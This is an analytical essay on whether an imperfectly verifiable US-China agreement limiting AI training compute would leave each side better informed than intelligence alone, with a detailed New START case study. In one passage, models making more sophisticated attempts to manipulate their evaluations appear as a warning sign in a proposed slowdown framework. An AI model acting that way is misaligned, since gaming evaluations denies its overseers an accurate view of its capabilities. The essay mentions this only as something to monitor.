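# Judging an imperfectly verified AI agreement against what intelligence would show without one

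## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Some researchers and company heads have proposed that the United States and China agree to limit how they develop AI, or at least tell each other what they are doing. Each government would want to know whether the other was complying, but no method of checking could establish that for certain. Such an agreement can be judged by whether its checks would catch every violation (the strict standard) or by whether a state would be better informed and safer with the agreement than without it (the comparative standard).

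An agreement can fail the strict standard and still pass the comparative one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state B runs ten large AI data centres. Without an agreement, state A's spies and satellites would find six of them and learn little about the work inside. Under an agreement, B declares nine, lets A's inspectors walk through them, and hides the tenth. The agreement fails the strict standard because B is cheating undetected. It probably passes the comparative standard because A knows about nine sites instead of six, has seen inside them, and can assign its analysts to look for others.

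It has probably succeeded, but the hidden site may be the one that matters. A may also have slowed its own AI work in return for B's promise, which it would not have done without an agreement. If so, whatever A still doesn't know can hurt it more than before.

American officials have used the comparative standard in public. When the Senate was considering New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told senators that the choice was "between this treaty and no treaty". Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief negotiator, repeated the line to the Armed Services Committee (Gottemoeller 2010, *The New START Treaty*). Applying the same reasoning to AI requires a no-agreement baseline, which is an estimate of what a state would know about its rival's programme from its own intelligence and public sources if the two had no agreement.

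### Monitoring, verification and the tools for them

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what another state is doing, and verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping an agreement. People often use the two words interchangeably. In her 2010 testimony, Gottemoeller warned senators against confusing the State Department's assessment of whether the treaty was verifiable with the intelligence agencies' levels of confidence in what they could monitor. The department's judgement drew on the agencies' evidence, but also on legal interpretation, information from elsewhere and analysis of Russia's compliance.

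An analyst looking at satellite pictures might be quite sure that a new building beside a substation is a data centre. But whether it breaks an agreement depends on how the text defines a data centre, when the owner had to report it, and how many chips it holds. So good monitoring can leave verification unsettled. Agencies may also monitor an item badly without much harm to verification, if a state would gain little by cheating on it.

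The State Department's question in 2010 was narrower than the strict standard. Gottemoeller described it as whether the United States could detect significant cheating, or Russian preparations to exceed the limits, well before either threatened American security. The question therefore covers both the size of a violation and when it is detected. The response window is the time between the start of a violation and the point at which a response comes too late. A covert programme is activity that a party hides although an agreement forbids it or requires the party to declare it. The detection probability is the chance of finding such a programme within a stated time. A 90 per cent chance of finding a secret site within three years is of little use if the response window is six months. Breakout is the related danger that a party leaves the agreement or breaks its limits, perhaps openly, fast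 enough to gain an advantage before others respond.

National technical means are the satellites, signals interception and other intelligence collection that a state runs itself, without needing the other side's cooperation. Under some nuclear treaties, Washington and Moscow relied only on satellites and presumably spies for verification, according to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

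Other tools depend on a state's consent. A declaration is a state's formal statement of what it has, where, and for what purpose. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a declared site. The treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons combine the two. Baker describes how states report the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors then measure it, check the layout of the facilities and keep them under surveillance.

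Inspections of this kind check whether a state's declaration is true, so they can miss whatever the state left out. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, and the older system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker adds that outsiders discovered the associated weapons programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any programme produced a weapon. This record doesn't fully support either side of the argument.

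Inspectors depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to look beyond the declared sites. A challenge inspection, which a party demands at a suspected site, lets them follow up on those tips. A satellite picture may raise a suspicion that more pictures cannot settle but an afternoon's visit might. A state that signs a treaty keeps its satellites, so the comparison is usually between intelligence alone and intelligence plus whatever the treaty adds, minus whatever it spoils.

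### Why chips and data centres

An agreement on AI could cover anything from research papers to finished products, but proposals usually concentrate on the computing used for training, the process in which a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a model to set its internal values. This computing is easier to monitor than code and trained models, which are files that can be copied onto a drive a person can carry. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a building to house the chips. Inspectors can count chips, and satellites can see some of the buildings. Baker limits the nuclear comparison to this kind of large-scale training because checking it looks relatively tractable, provided that ordinary commercial chips do not offer a way round the rules.

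Chips differ in computing power, so counting them requires a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022 and performs roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations per second at a precision common in AI training. A chip three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents. The unit is rough, since chips also differ in memory and in how well they work together, but it lets an inspector add up the computing power of a hall of mixed chips.

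A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which a rule applies. Some thresholds apply to a single training run and count its total operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, used a figure of 10^25 operations to mark out the general-purpose models that it presumed to carry systemic risk. Others apply to a place or an owner and count capacity, for instance every site with more than some number of H100-equivalents. A short calculation connects the two. Suppose a developer keeps its chips working at 40 per cent of their top speed, a plausible rate for a large training run. For 100,000 H100-equivalents,

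10^5 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second.

At that rate a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A site with a tenth of the chips could finish the same run in a little under ten months. Limiting the size of a site therefore limits how fast it can finish a run, but a patient cheater with a small hidden site can still cross a threshold set in total operations.

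Larger sites are harder to conceal because they draw more power. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw as much as 70 megawatts before cooling, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A site drawing a tenth of that is much easier to hide among ordinary industrial users. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the power needed for a given number of H100-equivalents has been falling.

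A threshold also goes out of date, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing. Baker suggests that parties update the threshold so that it keeps covering the dangerous work. Otherwise, a state could obey the letter of the agreement while building what it was meant to prevent.

Chips are only a proxy for what governments care about. Counting them can establish where large-scale training could take place, and how much of it. Baker gives the example of a rule that would halt a model's training once its skill at cyberattack reached a set level on an objective test. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige them to slow down. These include AI doing more AI research on its own, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate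 their evaluations, and unusual jumps in the use of computing. Of these, only the jump in computing would show up in a count of chips or on an electricity meter. Checking the others would require looking at what the machines are running, which companies and governments will resist far more than a count of their chips.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started to talk, though about much less than this. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel ended with the change of administration in Washington (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start again (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating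 about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November. It was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The next day Trump said that the two had agreed to do some "joint guardrails". China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little (jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military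 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By 28 November neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

None of these announcements limits AI development or gives anyone a right to inspect. The military understanding would be especially hard to verify, because satellite photographs can't show whether an officer or a program approved a strike. Parts of the industry are pressing for something firmer. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publicly called for "pacing the frontier" and wanted the effort to extend eventually to China. Wagman regards the international part of that plan as the hardest, since holding back makes sense for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is holding back too.

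### Two positions

People who would accept an imperfect agreement compare it with having none. Intelligence agencies will watch a rival's AI programme either way. An agreement would give them declarations to compare with their pictures, inspectors who can go indoors, and a recognised procedure for asking about a suspicious building. A false declaration may also be useful, because the state that made it has to keep its story consistent through years of paperwork and visits. Wagman, who calls perfect verification impossible, would settle for making cheating detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that compliance is the rational choice.

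The opposing position is that a weak agreement mainly helps whoever breaks it. The cheater gains the standing of a signatory and a set of respectable sites to show visitors. Its rival slows down and may become more confident of the cheater's compliance than the evidence supports, which is called false assurance. Without an agreement, the rival would at least have stayed suspicious.

Baker describes a different danger in weak checking, which deters parties less, makes it less likely that anyone stops a violation, and gives each party a reason to cheat first for fear that the other is about to. The argument assumes that governments recognise a weak system as weak, which Baker thinks likely given how closely experts would study it. It also assumes that, without effective checking, each government either does better by cheating whatever the other does (the prisoner's dilemma) or would comply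 if it trusted the other, but lacks that trust (a low-trust assurance game).

False assurance arises when a government makes the opposite mistake and overrates the system. A critic can fear both outcomes, but can hardly expect both from the same government at the same time, and reducing one may worsen the other. For example, if officials said frankly how much their inspectors were likely to miss, they would reduce false assurance but also give a nervous party more reason to cheat first.

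## How to set out the comparison

An agreement can change four things that affect what state A knows about state B. A observes more, because inspectors can enter buildings that satellites only photograph. B may run covert programmes more or less often than it otherwise would. A can infer more from a single sighting, because a large data centre missing from B's declaration is evidence of a breach, whereas without declarations it would look like any other data centre. And if B does cheat, it will probably hide the work more carefully than it would from satellites alone.

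A fair comparison estimates all four with the agreement and without it, and follows the same activity in both cases. A programme is covert in the treaty sense only if a treaty forbids it, so it helps to choose an activity A would want to know about either way, such as running a secret site able to train a frontier model. The size of the site and the period of the search also have to match.

### When A finds nothing

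A's analysts will usually search and find nothing. How worried A should remain depends on the chance it would give a covert programme before looking (the prior, p) and on the detection probability (d).

Suppose p is 20 per cent. In 100 cases that look alike to A beforehand, B has a secret programme in 20 and nothing to hide in 80. If d is 50 per cent, A finds ten of the 20 programmes. That leaves 90 cases in which A finds nothing, and in ten of them B has a programme that A missed. The remaining risk is 10 in 90, or 11 per cent. In general:

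chance of a covert programme when A has found nothing = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the number of programmes A missed, and the denominator is that number plus the cases in which there was nothing to find. This ignores false alarms for now.

Suppose A has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a programme with its own intelligence and no agreement. (All the inputs here are invented.) An agreement then adds declarations and inspections that would catch 60 per cent of programmes by themselves. If the two kinds of search fail independently, B gets past both with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A's chance of detection, d, therefore rises to 80 per cent, and the risk that remains when A finds nothing falls to 5 per cent.

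But B knows the inspectors are coming. Suppose it buries the site, disguises the power supply and tells fewer people, so that A's own intelligence would catch only 25 per cent of programmes and the agreement's tools only 20 per cent. Then d is 1 − (0.75 × 0.8), or 40 per cent, and the remaining risk is 13 per cent. A is slightly worse informed with inspectors in the country than it was without them.

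A is worse off still if it doesn't realise this. If A believes that d is 80 per cent when B's precautions have cut it to 40, A will put the risk at 5 per cent when it is really 13. That eight-point gap is the false assurance that critics of weak agreements fear. A year without a finding will hardly correct the mistake, because A should expect to find nothing in 84 cases out of 100 if d is 80 per cent, and in 92 if d is 40 per cent.

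A can also misjudge p. If it takes B's signature as proof of good intentions and lowers p to 5 per cent, it will put the remaining risk at 3 per cent, even if its d of 40 per cent is correct.

### How B responds

The calculations so far assume that p is 20 per cent both with and without an agreement, which keeps them simple but is probably wrong. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, calls it myopic thinking to change a verification system and assume that the other side will behave as before.

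An agreement can leave A safer even if it makes any programmes that survive it harder to find. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) sorts possible treaty partners into violators, who cheat whatever the checks, compliers, who never cheat, and deterrables, who cheat unless the checks are good enough. A doesn't know which it faces. Suppose its 20 per cent is split equally between violators and deterrables, and the agreement deters the deterrables. Then p falls to 10 per cent. Even if the remaining violators hide so well that d is only 40 per cent, the risk when A finds nothing is 6 per cent, compared with 11 per cent without an agreement.

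The prior chance can also rise, because a secret lead becomes more valuable to B if A slows its own AI work under the agreement. If this raises p to 30 per cent while d improves to 60, the remaining risk is 15 per cent, so A would face more danger despite detecting more.

Game theorists began working on this problem during the Cold War. In an inspection game, an inspector decides how to check, an inspectee decides whether to break the rules, and each chooses with the other's likely choice in mind. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces the field to work by Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn, who modelled one side planning its inspections while the other looked for a moment to violate a treaty secretly. In the solution, the players typically randomise, since an inspector who keeps to a known timetable is easy to avoid.

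Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, assume that any illegal act is strategic and look for the inspection scheme that would ideally induce legal behaviour. Such models generally have a detection threshold above which cheating is no longer worthwhile. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates such a threshold for a pause in AI development.

If B cheats strategically, A can't calculate d by averaging over its checks. Suppose A would catch 90 per cent of attempts to run forbidden work at a declared site but only 30 per cent of secret sites. B will build a secret site, so d is about 30 per cent, not the average of 60. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes this point about verification systems in general, with two reservations. A cheater may have practical reasons to take the riskier route, and it may spread small violations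 over several routes, which could be harder or easier to catch.

### When A finds something

Real evidence also misleads in the other direction. A new building with heavy cooling equipment may turn out to be a cryptocurrency mine. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, therefore treat inspection as a statistical test carried out inside a game, and such a test has two error rates. One is the chance of missing a violation, which is 1 − d. The other is the chance of raising an alarm when there is no violation, written f here. When A's system raises an alarm,

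chance of a covert programme = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

With p at 20 per cent, d at 80 and f at 10, A's system will flag 16 real programmes and eight innocent sites in 100 cases, so an accusation would be wrong one time in three. If the false-alarm rate doubled, it would be wrong half the time. The risk that a programme exists when A finds nothing would rise only from about 5 per cent to about 6, so false alarms mainly weaken A's ability to accuse.

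False alarms matter more as cheating becomes rarer. If the agreement deters most violations and the share of sites that are cheating (p) falls to 5 per cent, the same system, which detects 80 per cent of violations (d) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent sites (f), will flag four real programmes for every nine or ten innocent sites. Only about 30 per cent of its alarms will be right.

O'Neill worked out an example in which both sides adjust to the system in use. The poorer system flagged 30 per cent of violations and gave false alarms in 20 per cent of innocent cases, while the better one flagged 76 per cent and gave false alarms in 10 per cent.

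| | Poorer system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other side cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of a violation after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of a violation after no alarm | 50% | 3% |
| Observer's expected benefit (1 = compliance and no accusation, −1 = undetected cheating) | 0.73 | 0.89 |

An alarm from the better system is more ambiguous because the other side would rarely risk cheating. Officials in the Reagan administration had asked for verification that left as little ambiguity as possible, but anyone who compared these two systems only by how ambiguous their alarms were would have picked the worse one.

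A detection probability quoted by itself can mislead for the same reason. O'Neill recalls that in 1979 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, described intelligence agencies as using "high confidence" to mean a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation. An agency could reach 100 per cent by treating every hint as a violation, but the resulting accusations would destroy the treaty. Weissenberger likewise equates a policy of always accusing with having no treaty.

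Declarations can make an alarm more reliable, because they leave fewer innocent explanations for it. Suppose A spots a large data centre it didn't know about. Without an agreement, A might expect to see such a building in 80 per cent of cases where B has a secret programme and 50 per cent of cases where B has none, since countries build data centres for many reasons. With p at 20 per cent, the sighting raises the risk only to 29 per cent. Under an agreement that requires B to list every large site, an honest B would leave one out only through a clerical error or a dispute over definitions. If that happens 5 per cent of the time, the same sighting raises the risk to 80 per cent.

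How much of this gain remains depends on how the agreement is drafted. Vague definitions make it easier for an honest government to leave a building off the list by mistake and for a dishonest one to excuse a deliberate omission.

### Forecasting the world without an agreement

An agreement would run for years, so the no-agreement baseline should be a forecast of what A would know about B over those years if the two had signed nothing. What A knows about B today is a poor substitute for that forecast.

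Without an agreement, B might build in the open, since nothing would forbid the work and companies like to advertise big data centres to customers and investors. A could then learn a lot from satellites, and an agreement would add less. But B might also hide its most important sites for ordinary security reasons, such as fear of sabotage, air strikes or the theft of its models. Some concealment already exists. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls. Whoever holds those chips has a reason to keep quiet about them with or without an AI agreement.

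Without an agreement, B could also block A's view by putting equipment under large roofs, encrypting more traffic or interfering with satellites, since it would have made no promise not to. If A thinks open building (d at 80 per cent) and heavy concealment (d at 20 per cent) are equally likely, the average d is the 50 per cent used above. A should still test the agreement against each case separately, because the agreement might be nearly useless in one and very valuable in the other.

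Most of the measured detection rates available to forecasters come from sites that nobody tried to hide. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a satellite-image classifier that identified every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, a size they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four of the smaller sites. They warn that these figures assume no deliberate concealment. If an owner hides the building, they can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

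This is a selection problem, in which the cases available for measurement differ from the cases that matter. O'Neill notes that seismologists' data on detecting nuclear tests came from explosions that nobody had tried to conceal, so a realistic estimate would need a physical model of the evasion technique. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated data-centre power use in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They caught nearly all undisguised training but could miss it in most short observations when the operator used the strongest disguise.

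Track records have a similar weakness. Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, which is encouraging, but an undiscovered violation would leave the same record. Epoch AI's figures on chip smuggling give some idea of how large the gap between known and actual violations can be. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000.

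A can reduce the problem by having its own engineers disguise a site and testing whether its analysts find it. It then has to apply the same discount for concealment to both forecasts, with and without an agreement. A critic who assumes that B will hide sites expertly under an agreement, but uses the detection rate for unhidden sites as the baseline, has decided the result in advance. So has a supporter who assumes expert hiding only in the forecast without an agreement.

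### What better information is worth

Information helps A only if it changes what A does. Suppose A can protect itself with a crash programme that costs 10 units. If B has a secret programme and A has no crash programme, A loses 100 units. To keep the sums simple, assume that the crash programme removes the whole loss and that A still has time to start one if it detects B's work. A should then start the crash programme whenever it thinks the chance that B has a secret programme is above 10 per cent.

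With p at 20 per cent and no false alarms, the earlier figures lead to these results:

| Situation | Real risk when A finds nothing | Risk as A sees it | What A does | Average cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, d = 50% | 11% | 11% | Always runs a crash programme | 10 |
| Agreement, d = 80% | 5% | 5% | Runs one only if it finds something | 5.6 |
| Agreement, d = 40%, and A knows it | 13% | 13% | Always runs a crash programme | 10 |
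| Agreement, d = 40%, but A believes 80% | 13% | 5% | Runs one only if it finds something | 12.8 |

Without an agreement, A plans for the worst and pays for the crash programme every time, although B has nothing to hide in 80 cases out of 100. The good agreement nearly halves A's costs, mostly because A no longer pays for the programme every time. The agreement may have a further benefit that the table leaves out. Without it, B would see A's crash programme and might start a secret one in reply.

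The weak agreement does no harm if A knows it is weak and keeps protecting itself, but it does harm when A overrates the checks and stops doing so. This is the critics' best case, and it depends on A's mistake as well as B's cheating. It also depends on A's decision threshold. If the crash programme cost 4 units instead of 10, A would run it even at a perceived risk of 5 per cent, and the false assurance would do no harm.

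The table also leaves out whatever A gave up to get the agreement. If A has slowed its own AI work, the loss from an undetected programme may be well above 100, and a fair comparison has to include that.

### Errors in counting the gain

Inspectors under an agreement might miss a secret site with 10,000 chips, but A might also miss it without inspectors. That possibility alone is therefore not a reason to favor or reject the agreement. Opponents who raise it sometimes compare the agreement with perfect detection. Their objection needs a further claim, for instance that the agreement makes such a site more likely, better hidden or more damaging.

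Supporters tend to make the opposite error of crediting the treaty with everything A learns while it is in force. In the example where d reaches 80 per cent, A would have detected half of the programmes with its own intelligence. Declarations and inspections would catch 60 per cent by themselves, but half of those programmes would have come to light anyway, so the agreement adds 30 points.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues score the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, and New START gets 56.84. Their index compares how thoroughly negotiators designed the checks, including provisions on national technical means. It doesn't estimate what each side would have known without the treaty, so New START's score doesn't measure what the treaty added.

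Satellite intelligence sometimes counts as a benefit of the treaty. If B promises not to interfere with A's satellites and keeps the promise, the treaty gets credit for the pictures B would otherwise have blocked, but not for those A would have taken anyway.

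## The comparison tested on a nuclear treaty: New START, 2010 to 2026

American senators had to make this comparison in 2010, when they debated New START. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The previous treaty, the 1991 START treaty, had expired on 5 December 2009, before the two governments finished negotiating its replacement. When the Senate floor debate began, American inspectors had not visited a Russian base for about a year, so officials already had some experience of monitoring Russian forces without a treaty.

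The chair and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee both reviewed the classified evidence on how well intelligence agencies could monitor New START and came to opposite conclusions.

### The case that the treaty would show more

Dianne Feinstein, the chair and a Democrat, supported ratification. In *New START Treaty*, Feinstein (2010) told the Senate that the treaty would allow 18 inspections a year. Ten would check warhead numbers. Once American inspectors named a base, Russia could not move missiles, launchers or bombers away from it. When the inspectors arrived, the Russians would tell them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors would then choose one missile and count its warheads themselves. The other eight inspections would cover weapons that were not deployed and sites where Russia converted or destroyed weapons.

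Russia would also have to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, and report when a missile or warhead moved into or out of deployment. Every missile and bomber would carry a unique code so the Americans could track it throughout its life. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything in ways that impeded verification.

Feinstein compared this with what the United States had at the time. Since START lapsed, she said, it had "essentially gone black" on inspections, data exchanges, notifications and telemetry, the technical readings a missile transmits during a test flight. She quoted James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, who had been asked to compare having the treaty with not having it from an intelligence point of view alone and answered, "We're better off with it."

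General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, called having neither limits on Russia's forces nor insight into them "the worst of both possible worlds", in testimony reproduced in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty. Planners would have to estimate those forces and might build too little, which would be dangerous, or too much, which would be wasteful. He also expected them to fall back on worst-case analysis, as state A did in the earlier example.

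Feinstein overstated her case when she said that a vote against the treaty would mean no monitoring at all. In the same speech, she acknowledged that the agencies would have to watch Russian nuclear forces with or without a treaty. She cited a press report that without one they would need to point more satellites at Russia, including some that could otherwise have supported the military in Iraq and Afghanistan. Her evidence supports the narrower claim that without the treaty, the United States would see less of Russia's forces and spend more on monitoring them.

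### Bond's objections

Kit Bond, the vice-chair and a Republican from Missouri, said he had at first been inclined to support the treaty. But in *New START Treaty* (2010), he concluded that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 warheads. Ten warhead inspections a year would sample only 2 to 3 per cent of the Russian force. If inspectors found a missile carrying more warheads than Russia had declared, that would prove the declaration false, but the total might still be below 1,550, and Russia could always find some excuse for the error.

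Satellites could not fill the gap, because they can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The agencies had told Congress of a similar limit under the earlier treaty. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992), they could count missiles in silos, submarine missiles and heavy bombers with virtual certainty, but could not tell whether Moscow had been truthful in 1990 when it declared that all its deployed submarine missiles of one type carried three warheads each.

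The agencies' inability to count warheads weighs heavily against New START under the strict standard, but partly helps it under the comparative standard, because they would be just as unable to count them without a treaty. Inspections add more where satellites reveal less, even if inspectors look at only ten missiles a year.

Bond replied that START had handled the problem better. It assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, based on its demonstrated capacity. The United States counted the missiles by satellite and multiplied by that number. New START counted the warheads actually loaded, so checking the total depended on Russia's cooperation, and Russia had obstructed warhead inspections under START.

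The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* called START's figure a surrogate for a surrogate, which could differ from the real number of warheads by a third. Both sides had a point, since START's method showed how many warheads Russia could load and New START's showed how many it had loaded.

The difference matters for breakout. Bond described how Russia could legally test a missile with six warheads, deploy it with one and store the other five nearby for a crisis. Inspectors would find no violation because the treaty allowed each of these steps. Bryan Smith, who drafted the committee Republicans' classified critique, makes the same argument in *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020). He adds that the intelligence agencies thought Russia was unlikely to cheat on the warhead limit partly because this legal route was more attractive.

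The Federation of American Scientists answered that the United States had more empty warhead spaces on its missiles than Russia did, so a race to fill them would favour the Americans. Neither side disputed that the spaces existed. In 2026 the Federation's *The Aftermath* estimated that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarine missiles. Inspections under New START could show that these spaces were empty on a given day, but did little to prevent Russia from filling them later.

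### What ten inspections can find

Bond's point about the size of the sample is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose Russia has N missiles, k of them carry more warheads than it has declared, and inspectors pick n at random. Write C(N, n) for the number of different groups of n missiles that they could pick. Of these groups, C(N − k, n) contain only honestly declared missiles. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the inspectors miss every overloaded missile, so

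chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Inspecting ten of 400 missiles samples 2.5 per cent of them, which is in the middle of Bond's range. If 40 missiles are overloaded, the probability that the first one inspected is not overloaded is 360/400. If it is not, the probability for the second is 359/399, and so on down to 351/391 for the tenth. The product of the ten fractions is about 0.34, so the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is 66 per cent. With four overloaded missiles, the chance is only about 10 per cent.

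| Overloaded missiles out of 400 | Chance of finding one in a year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 40% | 93% |
| 40 | 66% | over 99% |
| 80 | 90% | over 99% |

The five-year column assumes that inspectors draw a fresh random sample each year and that Russia keeps the same number of missiles overloaded throughout.

The Federation used a simpler version of this calculation against Bond, correctly arguing that the number of inspections matters far more than the fraction of the force they cover. If a tenth of the missiles are overloaded, ten inspections have a 67 per cent chance of finding one in a force of 100 and a 65 per cent chance in a force of 10,000. A 2.5 per cent sample is therefore a much better check than it sounds. But the Federation also expected that, over the years, inspectors would become nearly certain to find even small violations, which is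 true for 20 overloaded missiles but not for four.

The Federation also pointed out that the inspectors were testing whether Russia's declarations were true, not trying to estimate its total from ten missiles. Russia had to declare the total, with a breakdown by base. If the declarations were true, checking the limit took only simple addition.

Bond was still right that one overloaded missile would not prove a breach of the 1,550 limit. If Russia had declared 1,450 warheads and inspectors found one missile with four warheads instead of three, they could be sure only of 1,451. But the discovery would be evidence about the rest of the force. A year of inspections would turn up an overloaded missile 2.5 per cent of the time if there were just one, and 66 per cent of the time if there were 40. Finding one would therefore multiply the odds of widespread cheating, relative to a single slip, by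 about 26. To deal with the legal gap, Smith later suggested warning Russia that any mismatch between a declaration and an inspection would count as a violation of the warhead limit.

The formula also assumes that an inspector who looks at an overloaded missile will notice, and that Russia can't influence which missile is inspected. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), by a group of the treaty's critics, gave reasons to doubt both. Under START, Russia had put covers over some warheads that were so large that inspectors couldn't rule out extra warheads underneath, and the new treaty set no limit on the covers' size. The new treaty also gave a base 24 hours to prepare for inspectors, up from nine, and barred warhead counts on mobile launchers at maintenance facilities. If inspectors recognise an overloaded missile only half the time, their chance of catching the 40-missile scheme in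 a year falls from 66 per cent to about 40 per cent.

### Compared with what?

Bond conceded that the United States could monitor Russian forces better with the treaty than without it, but said that in some important respects the gain might be modest or even insignificant. He kept the details for a classified paper, so the public could not tell how much he thought the treaty would add.

He also disputed what the treaty should be compared with. He argued that if its main benefit was information, a much more modest confidence-building protocol could provide that without requiring the United States to cut its forces. He preferred to set New START aside and negotiate a better treaty. The Heritage group also compared New START with START, which had allowed 28 inspections a year and let Americans watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk.

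Neither alternative was available when the senators voted. START had expired, and the George W. Bush administration had already dropped the Votkinsk monitoring from its own proposals, according to Feinstein. That administration had also suggested something close to Bond's protocol, with voluntary data exchanges and visits, but Russia wanted a binding treaty and the two sides failed to agree. Russia might have answered differently in 2011, but Bond needed a reason to expect that it would.

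His argument about what the United States gave up holds up better. Feinstein herself said that Russian forces were already below the new limits or close to them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States cut 104 deployed launchers and 215 counted warheads between the signing and 2014, while Russia cut 23 launchers and 25 warheads. Those extra cuts were part of what the United States gave up to get the information, though Chilton thought the forces allowed by the treaty would still be enough for deterrence.

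The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, and it took effect the following February.

### Four interruptions

Over the next 15 years the treaty's tools stopped working one after another, which gives some idea of what each had been worth.

| Period | Treaty tools still working | What American officials reported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 to February 2011 | None | Less insight into new Russian weapons |
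| 2020 to February 2023 | Declarations and notifications, but no inspections | Less confidence in Russia's declarations; Russia probably under the warhead limit at the end of 2022 |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | None, though Russia said it would keep to the limits | No large excess in 2024, but possibly a small one |
| Since February 2026 | None, and no limits | No more annual compliance reports |

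The first gap was a mild test because the United States entered it with a detailed understanding of Russia's forces, which the Foreign Relations Committee credited to 15 years of inspections. An arsenal of large missiles changes slowly, so most of what American analysts knew in December 2009 was still true a year later. The gap shows how an agency copes as its information ages, which is easier than starting with nothing.

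The second interruption comes closest to isolating the value of inspections. The two governments agreed to suspend them in 2020 because of COVID-19, but Russia kept sending data and notifications. The Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* quotes the State Department's report on 2022. Without inspections, the department had less confidence in the accuracy of Russia's declarations, but it still judged that Russia was likely under the limit at the end of the year.

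On 28 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally notified Washington that it was suspending the treaty. It stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States withheld its own in response. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), US officials had high confidence that Russia made no large-scale move above the treaty's limits in 2024. They thought it had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have gone slightly over it at times. They could not certify that Russia had complied, and they could no longer report its total forces or list its reductions.

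Intelligence was still useful. The Federation points out in *The Aftermath* that even the suspicion of a small excess came from national technical means. But satellites and other intelligence could not confirm or rule out that excess. The State Department explained what was missing. The twice-yearly declarations had provided a baseline for warhead numbers. Notifications had shown when missiles entered storage or a submarine went in for long repairs, either of which changes the number of deployed warheads. Inspectors had been able to check individual missiles, and the risk of being caught had discouraged false declarations.

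State Department officials wrote that restoring the full system would have left some uncertainty about the exact number of warheads, though the extra information would have been uniquely valuable. The sampling table suggests that if Russia had hidden a few extra warheads on three or four missiles, ten inspections would probably have missed them. If Russia had gone over the limit openly, for instance because a submarine returned from repairs, an honest declaration would have shown the excess without inspectors having to find it.

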